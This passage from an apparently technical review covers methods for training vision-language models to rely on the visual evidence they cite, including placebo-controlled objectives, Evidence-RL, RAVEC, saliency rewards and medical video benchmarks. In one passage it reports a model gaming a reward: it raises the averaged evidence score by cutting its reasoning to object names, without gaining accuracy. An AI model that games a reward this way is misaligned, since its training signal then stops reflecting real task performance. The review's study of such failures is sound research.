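Training with GRPO, an IoU reward and the placebo-controlled objective at a weight of 0.01 gave the best combination of accuracy and dependence on the evidence. All the models in the next table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on the same 2,400 examples at two frames per second. The Γ values come from 600 questions about videos outside the original audit. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training runs.

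| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Γ |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an IoU reward | +15.9, +15.8 | +0.04, −0.07 |
| Placebo-controlled objective | +3.9 | +1.50 |
| Both | +15.3, +15.9 | +0.88, +0.92 |

The added term barely reduced accuracy and raised Γ to about 0.9, far above the 0.23 possible by chance. When training started from TimeZero, the combination raised Γ by 1.04 and accuracy by 1.0 point. The trade-off between accuracy and dependence on the evidence is therefore much milder than the experiments with α suggest, at least on the dataset used for training.

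The combined training was also less sensitive to changes in the instruction's wording. Under one new wording, two runs trained with the placebo-controlled objective alone differed in Γ by 0.78, more than many of the effects under study. Under another, one of these runs gave no interval for 65% of undamaged videos, compared with 0.5% for the base model. With the combined training, the two runs stayed within about 0.05 of each other in Γ under each new wording, and the model gave an interval for at least 99% of undamaged videos under all eight wordings tested.

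The gain in dependence did not carry over to a different frame rate. A model trained with the objective on 16 frames per video had a Γ of only 0.06 when tested at two frames per second. Using all 8,434 available examples raised Γ to 0.23 but left accuracy 5.7 points below the base model's.

### What the models do when the event is missing

Training partly guarantees a high Γ, because the loss contains almost the same quantity. Tests in which the model writes a new answer are more independent of the loss. Jin and colleagues gave models 1,000 test questions and blacked out either the frames showing the event or the same number of other frames.

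| Model | Correct, original video (%) | Correct, other frames hidden (%) | Correct, event hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 48.9 | 54.3 | 17.0 |
| SFT | 61.2 | 62.0 | 28.5 |
| Placebo-controlled objective | 52.3 | 55.8 | 8.7 |

The placebo-controlled model was slightly better than its base when the event was visible and about half as accurate when it was hidden.

Some of this change comes from refusals, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B can reply that there is no such event. The comparison covers questions that each model answered correctly when other frames were hidden. When the event itself was hidden, the share of these questions for which the model gave no interval was 21.5 points higher for the trained model than for the base model. When the trained model still gave an interval, it was wrong 10.4 points more often. For someone searching a recording, a refusal is more useful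 than a confident guess about footage that does not show the event.

The extra dependence was also concentrated in the decision to answer. Jin and colleagues divided Γ among the parts of the written answer. The opening and closing markers accounted for 0.86. The first token after the opening marker, which commits the model to a time or a refusal, accounted for 0.79, and the rest of the timestamps for only 0.07. This model had therefore mostly learned to check that the event was present before answering.

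A model can also learn to depend on the evidence without learning to refuse. VideoChat-R1's answer format has no option to refuse, so its rise in Γ came entirely from the timestamps. With the event hidden, it gave a wrong interval 15.0 points more often than its base model. Models trained with the combined objective rarely refused. With the event hidden, one gave no interval for 1.4% of questions, compared with 11.0% for its base model, and it gave wrong intervals for the questions it no longer answered correctly.

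To remove all refusals, one test forced models to write an interval for every question. Relative to its base, the placebo-controlled Qwen model then lost 15 points more accuracy when the event was hidden than when other frames were hidden. For SFT, the difference was 5 points.

### Whether the dependence follows the question

A model might satisfy the objective by checking whether the frames at the times named in the answer are damaged, without relating those frames to the query. To test this, Jin and colleagues used videos with two annotated events. For example, if a man fixes a doorknob and later drinks coffee, they always score the doorknob interval, but they ask about either event and hide either event.

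When the query is about the doorknob, hiding the repair should do more harm than hiding the coffee. When the query is about the coffee, hiding the repair should still have the larger effect on a model that only checks the times in the answer. For a model that follows the query, hiding the coffee should now have the larger effect, probably because it makes the model less likely to give any interval.

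For the placebo-controlled Qwen model, the extra harm from hiding the event in the scored answer rose by 1.59 nats per token when the query was about that event and fell by 1.27 when it was about the other event, so the dependence moved with the question. This reversal appeared in ten of the eleven models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero and Time-R1. In models trained from VideoChat-R1, the effect shrank by half to two thirds but did not reverse, so these models were responding partly to the position of the damage. SFT changed the extra harm little with either query.

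The model trained with the evidence margin alone also passed this test, although it reacted strongly to irrelevant edits. Following the query therefore does not guarantee a low control drop.

Two other checks suggest that the models had learned to depend on the event itself. Hiding an equally long stretch just before or after the event changed the probability of the answer by almost the same amount as in the base model. The dependence also appeared with edits not used in training. Scrambling image patches gave Γ values of 1.12 to 1.79 across five models, and blurring had a small effect that grew as the blur became stronger.

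The new training had a less consistent effect on how the models handled unanswerable queries. When asked about an event from a different video, Time-R1 refused 5% of the time before the training and 40% afterwards, while its refusals of valid queries rose only from 0% to 2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals rose from 12% to 21%, but it also refused 5% of valid queries. TimeZero never refused, either before or after the training. Training a model to rely on seeing an event therefore does not reliably teach it to recognise when a query does not fit the video.

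These experiments cover only temporal grounding, so they do not show whether the objective would make a separate answer, such as "garlic", depend on the span the model cites for it.

### Evidence-RL: the same test inside a reward

*Evidence-RL* (2026) applies a similar comparison to ordinary answers, but for questions about still images. Its labels are object boxes from COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. Nobody marked the boxes as evidence for a particular question, so a box may not contain the information needed to answer it.

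The model writes several answers to a question. For each one, the software removes the information in the proposed evidence region by replacing its image features with the average of neighbouring features. It repeats this for several control regions of the same area elsewhere in the image. Let s be the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer when a region is removed. Then

m = tanh([s for the evidence region − average s for the controls] / standard deviation of s for the controls)

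reward = correctness × ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1 × m.

A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. The value of m lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the answer depends more on the evidence region than on the controls. A correct answer receives a reward of 1.04 if m = 0.5, 0.50 if m = 0, and −0.04 if m = −0.5. Among correct answers, GRPO can therefore favour those that depended more on the object.

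The reward is meant to depend mainly on correctness, with m ranking the correct answers, but the formula does not guarantee this. A wrong answer with m = 0.5 earns 0.05, slightly more than the correct answer with m = −0.5. If the box does not contain the real evidence, the reward can therefore discourage a correct answer based on the right part of the image. The reward also has no counterpart to the placebo bound, so a model could become more sensitive to the removal of any region and still earn a high reward, as long as removing the evidence region had the largest effect.

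The training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%. The other three models tested gained between 1.3 and 11.3 points. One of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's largest gains was on FREAK, a benchmark of images that contradict common expectations, such as glasses with one arm, where its accuracy rose from 12.2% to 26.4%. However, SophiaVL-R1, which was trained from the same base model with rewards for reasoning quality, reached 24.2%, so most of this improvement is possible without a deletion test.

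*Evidence-RL* also compares its reward with a reward for correctness alone, using the same data and number of steps on Qwen3.5-9B. The average score was 73.8% with the evidence term and 61.2% without it. This 12.6-point gap probably overstates the value of the evidence term, because the correctness-only model scored far below the base model on some tests. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, it fell from 66.2% to 36.0%, which suggests something else went wrong in training. On VLMsAreBlind, a test of simple visual perception, the two versions scored 73.1% and 72.9%, both far above the base model's 46.4%.

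In a check on an untrained model, the average m was 0.268 with the proposed boxes and 0.015 with random object boxes, which showed that the reward responds to the content of the region. That makes the reward a reasonable signal, but the check does not show whether the accuracy gain would disappear if a model were trained with random boxes. The main results are all accuracy scores, so they do not show how much more the trained models' answers depended on the evidence.

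Training changed some behaviour as intended. One ScienceQA question asks for the mass of a cement truck and comes with a blank image. The base model picked the sensible option, 20 tons, while the trained model replied that it could not tell from the image. This reply counted as wrong on the benchmark, and many users would also consider it wrong, since the question needs no image. Rewarding a model for depending on an image can make it less likely to use knowledge that it should use.

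Another version of the reward averaged m over the whole written reasoning instead of measuring it on the final answer. With this version, the model earned higher rewards during training, but its average accuracy was slightly lower. On counting questions, it cut its reasoning to an average of 3.6 tokens, mostly object names. Words that connect one step to the next depend little on the image, so the model could raise the average m by leaving them out.

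### RAVEC and shuffled boxes

*RAVEC* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses annotated regions to correct individual tokens in a model's reasoning. The annotators of the training regions had access to the correct answer, but the model did not. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model predicts each next token twice, once from the original image and once with the evidence region pixelated. If a token such as "7" is more likely with the original image than with the pixelated one, the proposed correction raises its probability at that point.

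The method adds corrections to ordinary GRPO, which rewards correct answers. It applies a correction only if the correction agrees with both the reward for that response and the updates that other questions would produce. Across ten benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-3B averaged 54.4% accuracy with the method and 51.8% with GRPO alone. The 7B model averaged 61.0% and 59.6%, respectively.

The training does not compare the evidence region with a control region, but an ablation by Yang and colleagues serves a similar purpose. They shuffled the boxes between examples, so that the software pixelated the wrong part of each image. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 51.5% to 50.7%. On the seven benchmarks that also have scores for plain GRPO, the full method gained 2.6 points over GRPO, and the version with shuffled boxes gained 1.9.

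About three quarters of the gain therefore remained when the boxes were in the wrong place. Similarly, in the experiments with HINT and SCR, random regions worked as well as human ones. The correct boxes may have added a little here, but the difference of 0.8 points could be due to variation between training runs. Much of the benefit probably came from other parts of the method, such as the extra loss that keeps the model close to its slowly updated copy.

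In a separate diagnostic, Yang and colleagues compared pixelating the evidence with pixelating a random region of the same size. Pixelating the evidence changed the copy's predictions about twice as much, and had the larger effect for 72.7% of questions, so the labelled regions contained relevant information. But they did not compare the model before and after training, so the test cannot show whether the method increased the model's dependence on the evidence.

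### Rewards for attention and saliency

*Faithful-MR1* and *Saliency-R1* also aim to make reasoning use the right part of an image, but they base the reward on where the model directs its attention or on a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the answer.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the correct answer and had it draw boxes around the relevant regions of the image. In the first stage of training, the model being trained learns to direct about 80% of the attention from a special token to these boxes before it starts reasoning. The second stage masks the boxes and finds the words in the model's response whose probabilities change most. A correct response earns a bonus if those words attend to the image at least about twice as much as the other words do.

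The deletion is used only to select the words, and the bonus depends on attention. A model can attend more to an image without relying on it more, as the failure of attention supervision in the HINT experiments showed. The method also has no control region, so some of the selected words may be sensitive to any damage to the image.

Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 48.6% with ordinary SFT and GRPO to 49.2% with the first stage and 51.3% with both stages. Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether facts that the model had correctly read from a diagram served as steps in its written solution. This rate was 63.3% for the base model and 66.7% after training. *Faithful-MR1* calls the measure "faithful use", but it tests whether the written reasoning is consistent with itself. A model could write a consistent solution without basing its answer on the diagram.

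*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on 8,080 examples, each with a box around the region needed for the answer. The method computes a saliency map that traces the image's contribution to the answer through the model's written reasoning, and rewards the model for the share of saliency inside the box. The model also earns rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

Adding the saliency reward raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks by 1.5 points. The most salient point fell inside the box for 38.6% of test images, compared with 32.6% when the same kind of training omitted this reward. That increase mostly confirms that the model learned what the reward measured. Surprisingly, removing the answer reward but keeping the saliency reward lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points.

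Gong and colleagues tested their saliency maps on an untrained 3B model by deleting the most salient pixels first. This lowered the probability of the model's output more than deleting the pixels chosen by six other methods, so the maps were a fairly good guide to what that model used. Training on a saliency score can make the maps a less reliable guide. They include only the image's direct contributions, and a model could move those contributions into the annotated box while information from elsewhere still reached the answer indirectly. Repeating the deletion test after training, with regions of the same size as controls, would show whether the answers also depended on the boxes.

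## Results on unfamiliar datasets, annotation styles and medical data

A model trained on evidence labels may carry over only part of what it learned to new data. It may cite the right moments in unfamiliar videos, answer better on benchmarks that have no evidence labels, or keep relying on the evidence when the footage or the annotators' habits change. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others, and most studies test only one or two.

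### Citing evidence in new videos

Huang and colleagues tested EG-Reasoner, which they had trained with rewards for timed descriptions of evidence, on NExT-GQA and ReXTime without further training. The table compares it with its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and four models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning. "Both" is the percentage of questions for which the model gave a correct answer and a well-placed span.

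| Model | NExT-GQA answers (%) | NExT-GQA both (%) | NExT-GQA mean IoU (%) | ReXTime answers (%) | ReXTime both (%) | ReXTime mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 72.7 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 60.4 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Time-R1 | 78.4 | 19.4 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 17.9 | 25.4 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 75.6 | 20.7 | 30.8 | 63.6 | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| TW-GRPO | 74.0 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 60.8 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
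| VideoChat-R1.5 | 77.9 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 65.7 | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| EG-Reasoner | 78.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 64.8 | 25.5 | 34.4 |

EG-Reasoner located evidence best on both datasets. It also improved answer accuracy on NExT-GQA by 6 points. Its gains on its own benchmark may have come partly from phrasing answers like the GPT-4o references, but phrasing can't explain the gain on NExT-GQA, which is multiple-choice.

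Better answers did not always come with better citations. VideoChat-R1.5 answered the most ReXTime questions correctly but placed its spans less accurately than the base model. Even EG-Reasoner gave a badly placed span with about 70% of its correct answers on NExT-GQA and 61% on ReXTime.

Some ReXTime videos were also in EG-Reasoner's training set, so Huang and colleagues removed them and their questions from the test. VideoChat-R1 and VideoChat-R1.5 had trained on the validation split of NExT-GQA, which makes EG-Reasoner's lead there more impressive.

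The comparison leaves out the version of EG-Reasoner trained without the evidence reward, so it does not show how much of the transfer came from evidence labels. It also does not measure whether the model's answers depend on the evidence it cites. Models can answer most NExT-GQA questions without the annotated segment, so a higher score on that dataset may have nothing to do with the cited span.

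### Answering general video questions

Meng and colleagues tested Open-o3-Video on several benchmarks that require an answer but no evidence. They compared it with VideoRFT and Video-R1, two models that reason in text without citing times or boxes. The table gives accuracy, except for TVGBench, a temporal grounding test scored by mean IoU.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | Open-o3-Video | VideoRFT | Video-R1 |
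|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 62.4 | 63.6 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| WorldSense | 36.1 | 37.5 | 38.2 | 35.5 |
| VideoMMMU | 51.2 | 52.3 | 51.1 | 52.4 |
| LongVideo-Reason-eval | 59.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| TVGBench | 16.3 | 20.8 | 14.3 | 9.6 |

Open-o3-Video outscored its base model on every benchmark, but by little more than a point on the first three. Its 10-point gain on LongVideo-Reason-eval did not require evidence labels, since both text-only models did about as well. That benchmark also seems to be a weak test of finding brief events, because Open-o3-Video scored almost the same with 16 frames (69.2%) as with 64 (69.4%). Its clearest advantage was in localisation, where the text-only models did worse than the base model.

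Open-o3-Video also raised accuracy from 67.3% to 70.5% on STAR, which tests reasoning about everyday situations, and from 57.5% to 58.8% on CameraBench, which tests understanding of camera movement.

On VideoMME, the ordinary question-answer data kept Open-o3-Video from falling below its base model. With 5,000 of those examples it scored 63.2%, close to its score with all 15,000. The text-only variant scored 62.3%, about the same as the base. Evidence training therefore seems to have helped slightly when combined with ordinary questions and hurt accuracy without them. These are single scores a point or two apart, so the harm is more certain than the benefit. The team did not repeat the comparison of data mixtures on the other general benchmarks.

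### Fitting one annotation style

Annotators can disagree about when an event begins and ends. One may mark a man as fixing a doorknob from the moment he reaches for it, while another may mark only the time he spends turning the screwdriver. A model that learns one convention will score well against labels that follow it, even if it is no better than other models at finding the event.

Jin and colleagues measured this effect using TimeLens, which re-annotated the Charades-STA videos. They scored the same predictions against the old and new labels for the 870 test questions that appear in both sets. The first five models below are Qwen2.5-VL-7B and models trained from it. TimeLens-8B is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that the TimeLens developers trained on their own annotations.

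| Model | R@0.5, original labels (%) | R@0.5, TimeLens labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 52.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT | 62.2 | 33.1 |
| Time-R1 | 61.6 | 34.0 |
| TimeZero | 71.3 | 36.1 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 71.1 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (base) | 63.1 | 53.7 |
| TimeLens-8B | 43.2 | 62.4 |

Under the original labels, the three public models led Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9 to 19 points. Under the new labels, they were within 3 points of it, and SFT scored below it. TimeLens-8B, by contrast, trailed its base model by 20 points under the original labels and led it by 9 under its own developers' labels.

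Much of the reversal came from the length of the intervals. Suppose the original annotators mark a repair from 10 to 18 seconds and a model cites 12 to 15. The IoU is 3/8 = 0.38, which fails. Stretching the citation to 8 seconds around the same centre gives 9.5 to 17.5 seconds and raises the IoU to 7.5/8.5 = 0.88, without using any new information about the video. When Jin and colleagues set all of TimeLens-8B's intervals to 8 seconds, its score under the original labels rose 26 points for the same reason. Giving each prediction the exact length of its annotation instead added less than one further point.

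The public models followed events to new positions better than their base model did, so they had learned more than a convention. But most of their apparent lead depended on which annotators did the marking.

Γ, the change in dependence on the event's frames, was more stable. With the TimeLens intervals as the fixed answer, Γ was −0.03 for SFT and +1.21 for the model trained with the placebo-controlled objective. TimeLens-8B gained 9 points under the labels it was trained to match, but its Γ was +0.01, so it showed almost no extra dependence on those frames.

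### Events at unusual times

A model can also learn when events tend to occur in a video. Charades-CD splits the Charades-STA data so that one test set matches the training data's pattern of event times and another does not. Jin and colleagues used only questions their models had not seen in training. The table gives the gain in R@0.5 over the base model.

| Training | Gain, familiar times (points) | Gain, unfamiliar times (points) | Share of gain kept |
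|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2,400 examples | +19.5 | +7.0 | 0.36 |
| Placebo-controlled objective, 2,400 | +8.1 | +2.8 | 0.35 |
| GRPO with an IoU reward, 2,400 | +27.1 | +13.6 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with both, 2,400 | +26.2 | +12.1 | 0.46 |
| SFT, 4,800 | +20.0 | +9.2 | 0.46 |
| Placebo-controlled objective, 4,800 | +10.5 | +7.4 | 0.71 |

Only one of the two placebo-controlled models kept more of its gains, so the results don't clearly show that relying on the event itself protects a model against the shift. Both models gained less at unfamiliar times than SFT on the same number of examples. GRPO with only an IoU reward gained the most at unfamiliar times, although its Γ was close to zero. The test with familiar times has only 210 questions from 74 videos, so the shares of gains kept are rough estimates.

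This differs from the image experiments with VisFIS, where correct human labels improved accuracy on shifted tests. Part of the difference may be because VisFIS also trained models to answer from the evidence alone, while the placebo-controlled objective does not.

### Where accuracy and dependence part

Jin and colleagues then took models trained on Charades-STA and tested them on QVHighlights, another temporal grounding dataset, using its TimeLens labels. They ran some of the models on two software setups.

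| Training | Change in R@0.5, first setup (points) | Γ, first setup | Change in R@0.5, second setup (points) | Γ, second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +6.8 | −0.02 | +2.0 | +0.02 |
| Placebo-controlled objective | +0.1 | +1.30 | +0.4 | +1.19 |
| GRPO with an IoU reward | – | – | +12.2 | +0.09 |
| GRPO with both | – | – | +11.2 | +0.61 |

SFT improved accuracy on the new dataset without raising dependence, while the placebo-controlled objective raised dependence without improving accuracy. A developer's choice between them would therefore depend on whether they looked only at accuracy or only at Γ. Combining the placebo-controlled objective with an overlap reward avoided most of this conflict, as it had on Charades-STA.

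The accuracy figures should be treated with caution because they vary with the setup. The base model scored 31.9% on the first setup and 40.7% on the second, and the same SFT model's gain shrank from 6.8 points to 2.0. Many comparisons between published models depend on smaller differences than these. Γ hardly changed between the setups, though on the first it was based on only about 40 to 50 questions per model.

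The extra dependence, as measured by Γ, did not carry over to other answer formats. The placebo-controlled Qwen model had mostly learned to check for the event at the markers that open and close its answer. When Jin and colleagues asked for TimeLens's answer format instead, Γ fell to 0.06. It was also small in VideoChat-R1's format, which supplies the markers. But hiding the event in VideoChat-R1's format lowered the model's accuracy by 15 to 17 points more than hiding other frames did, relative to its base. The model therefore still depended on the event in that format, and Γ was a poor measure of that dependence.

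For answers to questions, the best evidence of transfer is that fine-tuning on EviCe also raised dependence on Video-Oasis, which another group built.

### Surgical video at unseen hospitals

Surgical operations follow a fairly fixed order, so a model can guess much of what is happening from how far along the operation is. In *Evidence-Aligned Benchmarking and Learning for Medical Video Language Models*, Gao, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) found that the surgical step could be named from a clip's position in its recording alone in 37% of questions about gastric bypass operations, compared with 7% when always naming the most common step. They removed such clues when they built MedVidBench-v2, a benchmark of 34 tasks from 18 surgical and clinical video datasets.

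They also looked for scoring rules that give high scores to answers made without the video. In one task, the model must identify when surgeons meet each criterion of the Critical View of Safety, a checkpoint in gallbladder removal. Because most criteria are never met in a given video, always answering "never met" earned 66.4 under the standard score, more than any trained model. In the temporal tasks, 30% of the questions are about events that do not occur in the clip. Always answering "none" earned 35.9 on the usual measure, slightly more than the best model that had not been trained on the benchmark.

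Gao and colleagues therefore score separately whether a model recognises that an event is present and whether it finds the right interval. They also added "blind windows", clips cut from whole recordings without regard to where events fall, because a clip cut around an event reveals roughly where the event is.

The study's own model depends heavily on the video. Without frames, its accuracy on multiple-choice tasks fell from 70.1% to 28.2%, and its box IoU from 44.4% to 6.7%. The study includes no matched deletion test, so it does not show whether an answer depends on the particular box or interval the model cites.

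The largest improvement in localisation came from changing the model's input frames. Many video models, including the Qwen models in this study, merge each pair of consecutive frames into one set of tokens. To locate the clipper at 15 seconds, such a model uses a blend of that frame and its neighbour. Gao and colleagues replaced the neighbour with a second copy of the target frame. The table gives mean box IoU for a 4-billion-parameter model on held-out recordings from the training datasets and on PhaKIR, a set of gallbladder operations from hospitals absent from the training data.

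| Version | Held-out recordings (%) | PhaKIR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, copied frames only at test time | 33.7 | 54.7 |
| SFT with copied frames and more pixels | 41.2 | 70.2 |
| The same, with new questions | 42.0 | 72.2 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 44.4 | 72.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without copied frames | 33.1 | 36.3 |

The new questions came from the same training recordings and existing annotations. Copying frames at test time, without retraining, raised the PhaKIR score by almost 21 points. Reinforcement learning with a reward for box overlap added only 2.4 points when the frames were still blended. The SFT model had learned enough from the boxes to do much better, but blending obscured the frame it needed. The effect is unusually large on PhaKIR because its frames are one second apart, so neighbouring frames can differ greatly.

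Locating events in time depended more on the reward. On blind windows, reinforcement learning raised the score for finding the right interval from 50.3 to 57.7, and it did equally well without the copied frames. It also made the model more likely to report events. On ordinary clips, the model found the event 87.9% of the time when there was one, up from 78.7%, but it correctly reported that nothing had happened only 76.3% of the time, down from 86.9%. In a search of surgical recordings, a person would have to check each of those extra false reports.

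Better localisation again had little effect on other answers. At the two hospitals in the HeiChole test, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 61.6% to 63.5% after the full training method, while the score for naming the actions and instruments in view fell from 59.8 to 59.1. Neither change was statistically clear.

### Brain scans with expert reasoning

Existing datasets supplied most of the labels for surgical video. *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead created labels from scratch for about 12,000 brain images used to assess dementia. Three doctors drew boxes around the relevant regions, described what was abnormal, graded it on standard clinical scales and gave a diagnosis of no, mild or moderate dementia. They worked separately and then agreed on the final labels. Building the dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work.

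The team used SFT to train models to produce the same four steps in order. Given an image and a question about the diagnosis, each model writes the box coordinates, description, grade and answer. The medical models they tested diagnosed more accurately after training on these steps than after training on the diagnosis alone. Training on the expert steps also worked better than training on reasoning written by GPT-4.1, which often contained factual errors and badly placed boxes.

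These comparisons do not isolate the value of the boxes, because the expert steps also include a severity grade, which is close to a diagnosis, and a written description of the damage. A version with the same text but no coordinates would be equivalent to the generic reasoning in *Chain-of-Frames*.

The model's answer may also not depend on the box it cites. The model writes the coordinates as ordinary text, which does not give it a closer view of the region, as VGR's copied image features do. It can write the expected coordinates and then describe and grade the scan from the whole image. Le-Duc and colleagues found discrepancies between their models' written reasoning and the regions it referred to, and they proposed a further training method to make the two agree.

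The test is also narrow because its 1,542 images come from only nine patients, so a model that misjudges one patient can lose a tenth of its score. None of the nine appears in the training set, but all the scans come from one public collection, so the results do not show how the models would do on scans from elsewhere.
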